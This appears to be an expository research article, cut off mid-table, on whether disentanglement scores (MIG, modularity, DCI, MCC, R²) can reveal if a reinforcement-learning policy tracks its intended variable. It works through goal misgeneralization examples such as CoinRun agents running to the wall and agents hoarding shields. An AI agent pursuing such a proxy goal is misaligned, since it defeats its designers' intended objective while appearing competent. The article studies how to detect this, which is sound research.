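# Can disentanglement scores show that a policy represents the intended environmental variables?

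## Policies, their internal codes and the scores that grade them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and sometimes receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. For example, an agent might learn a simple platform game in which it runs past obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In every training level, the coin is against the wall at the far right end. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end of the level will make the same moves and earn the same reward, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them train.

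An agent's *policy* is the function from its observations to its actions, and in most current agents a neural network computes it. Since watching the agent does not help, one might look inside the network. *Disentanglement scores* seem to offer a way to do this by measuring how cleanly a network's internal representation separates the variables of its environment. In a clean separation, one number inside the network might follow an object's position and another its colour. A high score would suggest that the network represents the coin and the end of the level separately. It is less clear whether a high score would also suggest that the policy goes for the coin, which depends on what the scores compare.

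### Goal misgeneralization

The true variables of an environment are its *factors*. In the game CoinRun, the coin's position is the *intended variable*, the factor that the designers want the policy to act on. The end of the level is a *correlate*, a factor that agrees with the intended variable in training but may not elsewhere. When the designers move the coin, an agent that has been tracking the correlate runs past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this behavior and defines the failure.

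Their definition concerns an agent that trains on a reward R and then acts in an environment where something has changed. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. To pin down "capably", they compare two explanations of the path τ that the policy traces through the changed environment. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function. The other treats it as a device, a rule that optimises nothing. Averaging over a prior η for each kind gives two probabilities for the same path:

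$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here R ranges over reward functions and d over devices. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation accounts for the paths it takes better, on average, than the device explanation. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate reward functions by how well they fit the behaviour. If two reward functions give each observed path the same probability, they keep their prior ranking, which is the same problem that arises on the training levels.

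*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition intended to cover any learning system. It provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if the model can be tuned to do the task well much faster than a model starting from scratch. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

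One of their examples shows how this differs from a loss of capability. An agent in a 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learns to follow an expert bot that visits them in that order. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully around the obstacles and collects one penalty after another. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, because standing still would have earned about zero.

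The correlate does not have to be perfect, either. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent gathers apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always around, and tested it on episodes of 200. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned it a reward and some apples had. The training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but the agent could still learn the wrong one because a policy with that goal also did well in training.

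Both definitions are about behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal. A disentanglement score is only about internal representations, so connecting it to either definition requires an account of how those representations relate to behaviour.

### Encoder, head and three questions

To connect them, cut the policy's network at some layer. The part before the cut is the *encoder* e, which turns an observation o into a list of *codes* c, where each code is one number (or one small group of numbers) in the network's internal representation. The part after the cut is the *head* h, which turns codes into actions. The whole policy is

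$$\pi(o)=h(e(o)).$$

Where to cut is up to the person doing the analysis, and a different layer gives different codes. Three questions about the intended variable now come apart:

1. Is it encoded? That is, could someone who saw only the codes work out where the coin is?
2. Does it have a code of its own, one that follows the coin and nothing else?
3. Does the head act on it, so that moving the coin, with everything else held still, changes what the agent does?

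A variable that has a code of its own is encoded. So is any variable that the head acts on, because the codes are the head's only input. But having a code of its own and being acted on are independent properties. An encoder might output two codes, the coin's position plus the wall's and the coin's position minus the wall's. Neither code represents the coin alone, yet a head that adds them gets twice the coin's position and can act on it. Or the coin might have a code that represents only its position, but the head doesn't act on it because it multiplies that code by zero.

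Whether the coin is encoded also affects how the failure is classified. Suppose training has produced an encoder that discards the coin's position, and the agent runs capably to the wall. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization as long as reward is low and the behaviour looks goal-directed. Shah and colleagues, however, would call it a failure of capability if quick tuning could not restore the agent's ability to find coins.

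### The scores, on one small table

Most of the scores start from a table with a row for each code and a column for each factor. Suppose the designers build test levels in which the coin and the end wall can each be to the left (−1) or right (+1) of the agent's starting point, and all four combinations are equally common. The training levels would not work because the two factors always agree there, which would make their columns identical. Suppose also that the encoder outputs two codes, where code 1 equals the coin's value and code 2 equals the coin's value plus the wall's.

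*Mutual information* measures how many bits a code tells about a factor. The entropy H(z) is the average uncertainty about factor z before anyone looks at the code, and H(z|c) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(c;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid c)$$

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) note in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* that mutual information is zero exactly when code and factor are independent. It reaches its maximum when each determines the other. In the example, the coin has two equally likely sides, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing code 1 removes all of that uncertainty. Code 2 is −2 or 2 half the time, which settles the coin's side, and 0 the other half, which leaves both sides equally likely. So code 2 carries half a bit about the coin and, by symmetry, half a bit about the wall.

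The table below lists these values along with two other measures of the link between code and factor, which come in further on.

| Code | Mutual information (coin / wall) | Correlation (coin / wall) | Probe importance (coin / wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 = coin | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0.41 |
| Code 2 = coin + wall | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0 / 0.59 |

The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each of the K factors, take the code with the highest mutual information, subtract the mutual information of the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy. Then average:

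$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(c_{j_k};z_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(c_j;z_k)\Big)$$

where $c_{j_k}$ is the best code for factor $z_k$. In the table the coin's gap is 1 − 0.5 and the wall's is 0.5 − 0, so the MIG is 0.5. A plain average of the best values would be simpler, and it would come to 0.75 here. Chen and colleagues preferred the gap because it guards against two things: codes that each blend several factors, and several codes that all repeat the same factor. With continuous codes someone has to estimate the mutual information first. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, did so by sorting each code's values into 20 bins over 10,000 data points.

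MIG works down the columns of the table. *Modularity*, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, works along the rows. An ideally modular code has high mutual information with one factor and none with the rest. Write $m_{if}$ for the mutual information between code i and factor f, $\theta_i$ for the largest entry in row i, and N for the number of factors. The template for code i is the ideal row: $\theta_i$ at the largest entry, which belongs to some factor $f_i$, and zero elsewhere. Only the other entries can depart from the template, and the deviation is the average of their squares, each entry first divided by $\theta_i$:

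$$\delta_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{f\neq f_i}\Big(\frac{m_{if}}{\theta_i}\Big)^2$$

and modularity is the average of $1-\delta_i$ over the codes. Code 1 matches its template and scores 1. Code 2 has equal information about both factors and scores 0. The average is again 0.5, though the agreement with MIG is an accident of the example. Add a third code to a perfectly clean pair, a second copy of the coin, and modularity stays at 1 while the coin's gap falls to zero and MIG drops to 0.5.

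Which of the two reactions is right depends on what one wants. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a good representation may spread a factor over several codes. For instance, two codes, the sine and cosine of the angle, represent an object's orientation more naturally than the raw angle, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. They also point out that their own score, modularity, does not measure whether every factor is well represented. An encoder whose only code represents the wall would have a modularity of 1 even though it does not represent the coin.

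*DCI* is a set of three scores, disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I), which Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced. It replaces mutual information with a *probe*, a separate predictor trained to recover the factors from the codes. The procedure is to run the encoder on data with known factors, train the probe, and read off how much it relies on each code for each factor. With a linear probe the reliance is the size of the regression weight. With a random forest (an average of many decision trees) it is the share of splits that use the code. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of code i for factor j, scaled so that each column sums to 1, with K factors and L codes. In the version of Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, the formulas are

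$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\quad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},\qquad D=\sum_i \rho_i D_i,\quad \rho_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_j R_{ij}$$

$$C_j = 1+\sum_{i} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij},\qquad C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_j C_j,\qquad I=\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\big(1-\text{loss}_j\big)$$

D is high when each code matters for only one factor, C is high when each factor needs only one code, and I is high when the probe predicts well. The weights $\rho_i$ exclude codes that the probe never uses.

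The last column of the table comes from a linear probe on codes scaled to equal variance. It gives I = 1, C = 0.51 and D = 0.38. D is low because the probe uses code 1 to predict the wall as well as the coin. It has to subtract code 1 from code 2 to cancel out the coin and recover the wall. Code 1 therefore has a D of only 0.13, even though it equals the coin exactly and scores a perfect 1 on modularity. Mutual information is computed for one code at a time, so it shows no link between code 1 and the wall. A probe uses the codes jointly, as a policy's head does, which is arguably an advantage of DCI. However, the probe is a different function from the head and may combine the codes quite differently.

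D depends heavily on the choice of probe. In *On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues treated the raw pixels of images as codes and got a D of 0.22 with a small neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest. Raw pixels are about as far from disentangled as a representation can be, so a D of 0.84 means little unless one knows which probe produced it.

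The *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, pairs each factor with one code. For d factors and d codes, *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives it as

$$\text{MCC}=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\text{corr}(z_j,c_{\sigma(j)})\big|$$

where σ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The search over pairings is there because the order of codes in a network is arbitrary: an encoder that listed the wall first and the coin second would otherwise score zero for no good reason. In the table the best pairing matches code 1 with the coin and code 2 with the wall, for an MCC of (1 + 0.71)/2, or 0.85.

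Finally, *R-squared* ignores the pairing altogether. Train a linear probe $\hat z_j$ on all the codes to predict factor $z_j$, and compute the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2_j = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j-\hat z_j)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(z_j)}$$

The reported figure is the average over factors. Here it is 1, since the wall is exactly code 2 minus code 1.

The example is easier to interpret between two extremes, an encoder that fully separates the factors and one that fully blends them. The values are again calculated exactly with linear probes.

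| Encoder's two codes | MIG | Modularity | D | C | I | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × coin, −wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coin, coin + wall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| coin + wall, coin − wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

R² and I stay at 1 throughout because all three encoders preserve both factors. These two scores measure whether a variable is encoded, while the others measure, in different ways, whether it has a code of its own. In the second group, MCC has an awkward scale, giving 0.71 to an encoder that every other score puts at zero. This matters because MCC is also the most popular score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 conference papers from neighbouring fields and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R², 2 on DCI and none on MIG.

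No column in that table measures whether the head h acts on the coin, because every formula takes only codes and factors as inputs.

All of these scores also need labelled factors, such as the true positions of the coin and the wall in each observation. In a video game, the program's memory holds those values. Outside simulators they can be hard to get, and *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaidi and colleagues, 2020) names this as a standing limitation of such scores on real-world data. Policies pose a further difficulty, because a code that follows both the coin and a correlate nobody thought to label will look like a clean code for the coin.

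MCC can be used without labels by comparing two networks' codes. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model from 20 random starting points on image datasets and computed the MCC between the resulting codes. A consistently high value shows that training keeps arriving at the same representation, but not which factors the representation follows, because two agents that had both learned only the wall would also have a high MCC.

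### Identifiability

A score grades a network that already exists. *Identifiability* is a property of the learning problem, and one can ask about it before training anything: do the data, together with some stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer? Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, state it for models that explain observations x by hidden variables. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if

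$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta=\theta'$$

In words, two models that predict exactly the same observations must be the same model, hidden variables included.

The standard counterexample uses hidden variables that are independent Gaussians of equal variance, which form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same when rotated, so a model can rotate its hidden variables, undo the rotation in the step that generates the observations, and fit the data exactly as well as before, even though each hidden variable is now a blend of the old ones. More data of the same kind will not help. Khemakhem and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner also observes something else, such as a class label or a time index, which shifts the distribution of the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved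 in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled codes from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumptions about both models and data.

Exact recovery is usually too much to ask for. Nobody minds if the coin's position turns up as the second code instead of the first, or in centimetres instead of metres. The usual definition therefore allows a named class of harmless changes. Let g be the process that turns factors z into observations, so that the codes are e(g(z)). Joshi and colleagues say that the encoder *identifies the factors up to a class G* if

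$$e(g(z))=t(z)\quad\text{for some transformation } t \text{ in } G.$$

Three classes are standard. In the examples, x is the coin's position and w is the wall's, both now free to take any value.

- Reordering and rescaling: (x, w) becomes (−3w, 2x).
- Elementwise nonlinear: (x, w) becomes (x³, tanh w). Each code is a smooth, invertible function of a single factor, and the order may change.
- Affine: (x, w) becomes (x + w + 1, x − w). Every code may blend all the factors, provided that the blend is linear, apart from a constant shift, and can be undone.

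Reordering and rescaling is a special case of each of the other two classes, neither of which contains the other. The affine class is enough for testing whether the coin is encoded, but it is too broad for testing whether the coin has its own code, because a code that thoroughly blends the coin with other variables would still count as a success.

Each score suits a particular class and can mislead outside it. R² suits the affine class because a linear probe can undo any linear blend, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a blend from a clean separation. MCC with ordinary (Pearson) correlation suits the class of reordering and rescaling. *ICE-BeeM* overstates its reach by describing MCC as unaffected by componentwise transformations in general. If a factor has a standard Gaussian distribution and its code is the factor's cube, each determines the other, but their correlation is only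 about 0.77. If the code is the factor's square, the correlation is zero. A variant of MCC that correlates ranks (Spearman) also covers the elementwise class, as Joshi and colleagues note, because a code that always rises with its factor preserves the ranking.

Mutual information does not change when an invertible function is applied to a code, so in principle MIG and modularity also belong to the elementwise class. However, Joshi and colleagues found that scores based on mutual information perform poorly for that class in practice.

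For DCI, the class depends on the probe. Eastwood and colleagues worked it out for the case where there are as many codes as factors and D, C and I all equal 1. If the probe is linear and its weights supply the importances, the codes are the factors up to order and sign, once all variables have been scaled to unit variance. If the probe is nonlinear, invertible and differentiable, the codes are the factors up to order and elementwise changes, but only if an importance of zero means that the probe ignores that code. Many importance measures fail this requirement because they average over the data. A code that helps the prediction on some inputs and hurts it on others can get an importance of zero even though the probe uses it.

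These results hold for perfect scores and equal numbers of codes and factors, and a policy network will rarely meet either condition. It usually has many more codes than the designers have listed factors. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition to this case by allowing one to select a subset of the codes, check that the subset recovers the factors, and ignore the rest. That is sensible when only the representation matters. In a policy, however, the head still receives the ignored codes and may be acting on one of them.

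## Two constructed policies with identical scores

Two policies simple enough to work out on paper show what the scores leave out. Let A be the intended variable, say the side the coin is on, and let B be the variable correlated with it, the side the end wall is on. Each is equally likely to be left or right. In training, both are left in 49% of cases, both are right in 49%, and each of the two mixed cases makes up 1%, so A and B agree 98% of the time.

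Encoder 1 outputs A and a noise code (a number unrelated to either factor), and encoder 2 outputs B and a noise code. In both policies, the head reads the first code and sends the agent to the side it indicates. Policy 1 therefore reaches the coin every time, and policy 2 reaches it 98% of the time. This small gap would not necessarily eliminate policy 2 during training, since the agents that hoarded shields in Shah and colleagues' apple game also relied on an imperfect correlate.

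### Calculating the scores

Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone knows A, the remaining uncertainty about B is the entropy of an event with a 2% chance, so

$$I(A;B)=1-\big(-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\big)=1-0.141=0.859\ \text{bits}.$$

Encoder 1's first code carries 1 bit about A and 0.859 bits about B. Its noise code carries nothing about either, so each factor's runner-up is zero, and the MIG is the average of two large gaps:

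$$\text{MIG}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(0.859-0)\big]=0.93$$

The first code's information about B lowers its modularity to 1 − 0.859² = 0.26. Modularity is undefined for the noise code, because Ridgeway and Mozer's formula divides by the largest entry in the code's row, which is zero here. For encoder 2, the 1 and the 0.859 swap places, and both results stay the same.

Suppose the designers build test levels in which A and B are independent. Encoder 1's first code then carries 1 bit about A and none about B. The gaps are 1 for A and 0 for B, the MIG is 0.5, and the modularity of the first code is 1. For encoder 2, the gaps are 0 for A and 1 for B, with the same averages. The table also includes MCC and a third encoder with separate codes for A and B.

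| Codes | MIG, 98% agreement | Modularity, 98% | MCC, 98% | MIG, independent | Modularity, independent | MCC, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1: A, noise | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoder 2: B, noise | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoder 3: A, B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Modularity here covers only the informative codes, and all values assume unlimited data.)

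Encoders 1 and 2 match in every column, so none of these scores can distinguish a policy that goes for the coin from one that goes for the wall. The first column also shows that, on the training distribution, MIG is much higher for an encoder that discards one of the factors than for one that separates both perfectly. In the encoder that separates both, the code for B carries nearly as much information about A as A's own code does, so the gap for A shrinks to 1 − 0.859. On independent data the order reverses. Computing MIG on ordinary training levels could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which network separates the factors better.

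### When the two variables always agree

Suppose A and B agree 100% of the time instead of 98%, as they do in CoinRun's training levels. Then I(A;B) is 1 bit, and encoders 1 and 2 both have a first row of (1, 1). The full table of mutual information is the same for both, so the problem is no longer that an average hides a difference. No other statistic would do better, because A equals B in every recorded case, and a spreadsheet of codes, factors and actions from policy 1 could just as well have come from policy 2. More levels of the same kind would only add more rows in which A equals B.

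### When they agree imperfectly

At 98% agreement, the full table distinguishes the encoders. Encoder 1's first row is (1, 0.859) and encoder 2's is (0.859, 1), so a reader who knows which variable each column represents can see that encoder 1 follows A. A sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 200 disagreements, and with codes this clean, one is enough to tell the encoders apart. At 99.9% agreement, the smaller entry would be 0.989 and the sample would contain about ten disagreements. With noisy codes and estimated mutual information, the difference between 0.989 and 1 might be hard to see.

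Suppose someone swaps the names of the two factors in the data file, so that the column for A is headed B and vice versa. MIG doesn't change, because it is an average over the columns. Modularity depends on the largest entry in each row, whichever column it is in. MCC is computed by trying every pairing of codes and factors, and the DCI scores are built from averages and weighted sums that don't depend on the names. None of these scores takes the intended factor as an input, so for any encoder they are the same whether the designers wanted the policy to follow A or B.

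This holds for any pair of factors, but the exact tie between encoders 1 and 2 also requires A and B to have a symmetric joint distribution, so that "coin left, wall right" is as common as "coin right, wall left". Because of this symmetry, encoder 1 with the names exchanged has the same table as encoder 2 with the original names. With less symmetric factors, the two encoders might get different scores, but the difference would come from how the factors are distributed, and either encoder could score higher.

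An easy improvement is to report the gap for each factor separately. On independent data, encoder 1 would get 1 for A and 0 for B, and encoder 2 would get the reverse.

Even this table can mislead, because it considers codes one at a time. Suppose we replace encoder 1's noise code with a flag S that is +1 if the coin and the wall are on the same side and −1 otherwise. If left is −1 and right is +1, then S = A × B. Knowing S alone doesn't help predict A or B, so its row is (0, 0), like the row for noise, on both the training data and independent data. But A × S = B, so a head that multiplies the two codes always runs to the wall. Judging by the table, this network would seem to have discarded B, even though its policy acts only on B.

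A linear probe misses this too, because it can only add codes. A small decision tree would catch it by splitting on A and then on S, which together determine B. The safe version of the test is therefore to let a flexible probe use all the codes together, on data in which A and B are independent. If B cannot be recovered that way, the head cannot be acting on B, because the codes are its only input. The test can rule a variable out, but a successful probe shows only that the head could be using the variable.

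### When both variables have their own codes

Encoder 3 is the best possible case for a disentanglement score. Each code is an exact copy of one factor, and the encoder scores 1 on every metric on independent data. A policy built on this encoder runs to the coin if its head reads code 1 and to the wall if its head reads code 2.

Both policies have the same codes, so every number calculated from codes and factors is also the same, including the full table and the output of any probe. Better estimates or a cleverer formula would not change this, because the two policies differ only in the head. A perfect score is therefore compatible with complete goal misgeneralization. It may even be slightly unhelpful as reassurance, since a policy built on encoder 3 can follow the wall, while one built on encoder 1, which scores only 0.5 on independent data, cannot.

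What separates the two heads is an intervention: change A, hold B fixed, and watch the action. Start from a level with the coin and the wall both on the right, and move only the coin to the left. Write a(A, B) for the action, with left as −1 and right as +1. The effect of the coin is

$$a(A=+1,\,B=+1)-a(A=-1,\,B=+1)$$

and it equals 2 for the head that reads code 1 and 0 for the head that reads code 2. One pair of levels settles it, since these heads have no randomness. The same comparison works at 100% agreement, where passive data is useless, provided that somebody can build the missing level.

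B must stay fixed, because if the designers mirrored the whole level, the coin and wall would both change sides and both agents would turn round. The comparison also separates A only from the variables that stayed fixed. If a patch of background colour always moves with the coin, an agent that chases the patch will also pass the test. Choosing which variables to change, and changing them when nobody can edit the environment directly, requires separate methods.

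At 98% agreement, the mixed cases in the training data are close to a natural version of this experiment. The two policies act differently in those cases, so their actions alone are enough to tell them apart, but none of the scores is calculated from the actions.

### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the codes

The calculations above assumed that somebody had recorded A and B for every observation. Well-known theory explains why a network generally can't find the true factors from raw observations alone.

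The theory grew out of *independent component analysis* (ICA), which tries to recover hidden signals, called sources, from mixtures of them. In the standard example, several people talk at once, a few microphones record the overlapping sound, and the task is to recover each voice. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent. If the mixing is also linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources can be identified up to order and scale, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains. But images are not linear mixtures of object positions, and this result does not extend to nonlinear mixing. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how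 to construct whole families of them.

One construction goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. Take two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and keep x₁ as the first "source". For the second, ask where x₂ ranks among all the cases that have the same x₁:

$$y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1)$$

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, y₂) therefore meets the independence requirement but may still be a thorough mixture of the real sources. The same construction works after any initial scrambling of the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that practically any function of the observations could therefore pass for an independent component.

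The flag S plays the same role for A and B as the rank does for continuous variables. A and B are heavily correlated in training, so a method that searches for independent factors would not choose that pair. It could choose A and S, which are exactly independent because the chance of agreement is 98% whichever side the coin is on. But it could also choose B and S, which are exactly independent too. The data fits "coin side, plus a rare mismatch" and "wall side, plus a rare mismatch" equally well, and independence gives no reason to prefer either description.

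#### The rotated Gaussian

Locatello and colleagues prove a theorem that applies this non-uniqueness to disentanglement. They start from the rotated Gaussian cloud described earlier, then extend the argument to factors with any continuous distribution by converting them to Gaussians and back.

For example, suppose the positions of the coin and the wall are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one level, the coin is at 0.9 and the wall is at 0.5.

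1. Replace each value by the point on a standard Gaussian with the same percentile. This gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

If only the coin moves, from 0.9 to 0.5, the new pair changes from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.5, 0.5). Both new variables change when only one object moves, so they are entangled with the old ones. Over many levels, however, the new variables are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, just like the originals. As with the rotated cloud, a model that uses them can fit the observations exactly as well as one that uses the originals.

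In general, let F convert each factor to its percentile, let Φ be the function that converts standard Gaussian values to percentiles, and let R be a rotation (or reflection) that mixes every coordinate with every other. The change of variables is

$$f=F^{-1}\circ\Phi\circ R\circ\Phi^{-1}\circ F.$$

The theorem states that if there is more than one factor and their joint density is a product, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

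$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Each variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z. The observations alone do not determine whether z or f(z) generated them, so any codes learned only from the observations will be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees observations without labels, that the factors are continuous and independent, and that nothing restricts how the factors produce observations beyond what the learner already knows. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold without independence, and Gresele and colleagues note that for independent draws, no fixed distribution over the factors is enough by itself for identifiability. The theorem does not strictly cover binary variables such as A and B because they have no density, which is why the example needed the flag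 S in place of a rotation. Side information, such as the time index mentioned earlier, can restore identifiability.

#### What happened when people trained the models

A theorem about arbitrary models does not rule out that the methods people use happen to favour the right answer. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six popular methods, all variants of the *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few codes and rebuilds the image from them. Each method adds a penalty meant to encourage separate codes. They trained every method at six penalty strengths, from 50 random starting points, on seven image datasets with known factors, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The models otherwise shared the same architecture, with ten codes each. They graded the results with six scores, including MIG, modularity and the D of DCI.

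On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

They also tried to identify good runs without labels. Quantities available during training, such as how accurately the network rebuilds the images, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Copying the best settings from another dataset beat or equalled a random choice only 59% of the time when both datasets used the same score, and 55% when the score differed too. The datasets were simple and the methods are from 2018 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But they agree with the theorem, since the unlabelled data did not determine the codes and much of the time the random seed did.

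#### Results that restrict the world instead

More recent theorems show that the factors can be recovered without labels under assumptions that rule out most of the alternatives. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that small changes in different factors always change the observation in perpendicular directions. Together with some smoothness conditions, this identifies the factors up to order and elementwise changes, even when they are correlated, as long as every combination of factor values can occur. The guarantee does not cover levels where the coin is always at the wall, which is where it is needed, because most combinations never occur in them.

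*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) assumes that the factors come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and that the map to observations is linear within each of several regions. It also requires that no linear change of variables, with or without a shift, leaves the factors' distribution unchanged. A pair like A and B would violate this condition because swapping them is a linear change that preserves their distribution. Even where the theorems apply, they don't show which factor each code represents, such as which code is for the coin and which is for the wall.

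### What labels change

These theorems do not apply to disentanglement scores, because the scores use labels. In the rotation example, an analyst with the true positions would see that each new variable has a correlation of about 0.69, in absolute value, with both the coin and the wall. The entangled codes would get a low score and the original factors a perfect one. Scores cannot identify a policy's goal for the reasons given in the A and B example, where the analyst had the labels, and not because of the impossibility theorem.

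### What a perfect DCI score establishes

Labels make a positive result possible. Eastwood and colleagues proved that, under the conditions on the probe described earlier, perfect D, C and I scores amount to identifying the factors.

D = 1 means that each row of the importance matrix has at most one nonzero entry, because spreading importance over several factors would lower the score. C = 1 means the same for each column. With as many codes as factors, the matrix must then match them one to one. I = 1 means that the probe predicts every factor exactly. If zero importance means that the probe ignores a code, each factor is a function of its matching code alone, and because the probe is invertible, each code is also a function of its matching factor alone. The intended variable is therefore encoded and has its own code, which answers two of the three questions about it.

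In the example, DCI with an ideal linear probe does better than MIG. On the training data with 98% agreement, encoder 3 gets D = C = I = 1, because the best prediction of A uses only A's code, even though B's code would be nearly as good. Encoders 1 and 2 both get D = 0, C = 1 and I = 0.96. Estimated importances are less clear-cut, and Joshi and colleagues found that correlated factors lower D even for clean codes.

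The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the score. Suppose that A and B always agree, and that an encoder outputs two identical copies of A. A linear probe may use the first copy to predict A and the second to predict B. D, C and I are then all 1, and the conclusion is correct for this data because the second copy equals B. Once the coin moves, the second copy no longer equals B. The analyst therefore needs labels for A and B, including cases in which they differ.

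In practice D can be far below 1. Eastwood and colleagues scored several representations on photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors. Using a small neural network as the probe, they measured D = 0.15 for a standard variational autoencoder, and D = 0.46 and C = 0.41 for a variant with a stronger penalty. Both had ten codes for the seven factors. Even if D were 0.9, we couldn't use the theorem to tell how close the codes must be to the factors.

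Eastwood and colleagues also proposed *explicitness* (E), a score that relates somewhat more closely to the head. They train probes of increasing capacity and record how quickly the error falls. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as the best one. In a test on 30 representations and 14 artificial tasks, they trained new, simple heads and compared their performance with the scores. For neural-network probes and heads, performance had a correlation of 0.96 with E and only 0.15 with D. With random forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80. So E seems to be a good guide to how easily a new head could learn to use a representation, but it is less informative about a head that has already been trained. In encoder 3, for example, E is 1 for both A and B, and a head that reads code 1 is exactly as simple as one that reads code 2.

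## Tests of the scores on correlated variables

The coin-and-wall calculations assumed exact codes and unlimited data. In practice, people compute the scores from finite samples, and networks rarely produce exact codes. Joshi and colleagues tested the scores under these conditions with hand-built encoders. They drew the factors from a random number generator and calculated the codes from them with a formula, without training a network. Because they knew how each code depended on each factor, they could attribute any wrong score to the scoring method.

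Unless they were varying these numbers, they used five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged over five random seeds. For scores that need a probe, they trained it on 80% of the samples and tested it on the rest. Some of their encoders copied the factors and others blended them, left some out, added surplus codes or produced pure noise. They checked the scores against four properties that a trustworthy score should have:

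| Property | MCC | R² | D (from DCI) | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors does not change an encoder's score | no | yes | partly | no |
| The score is 1 if the codes recover every factor that can vary freely, and lower otherwise | no | partly | partly | no |
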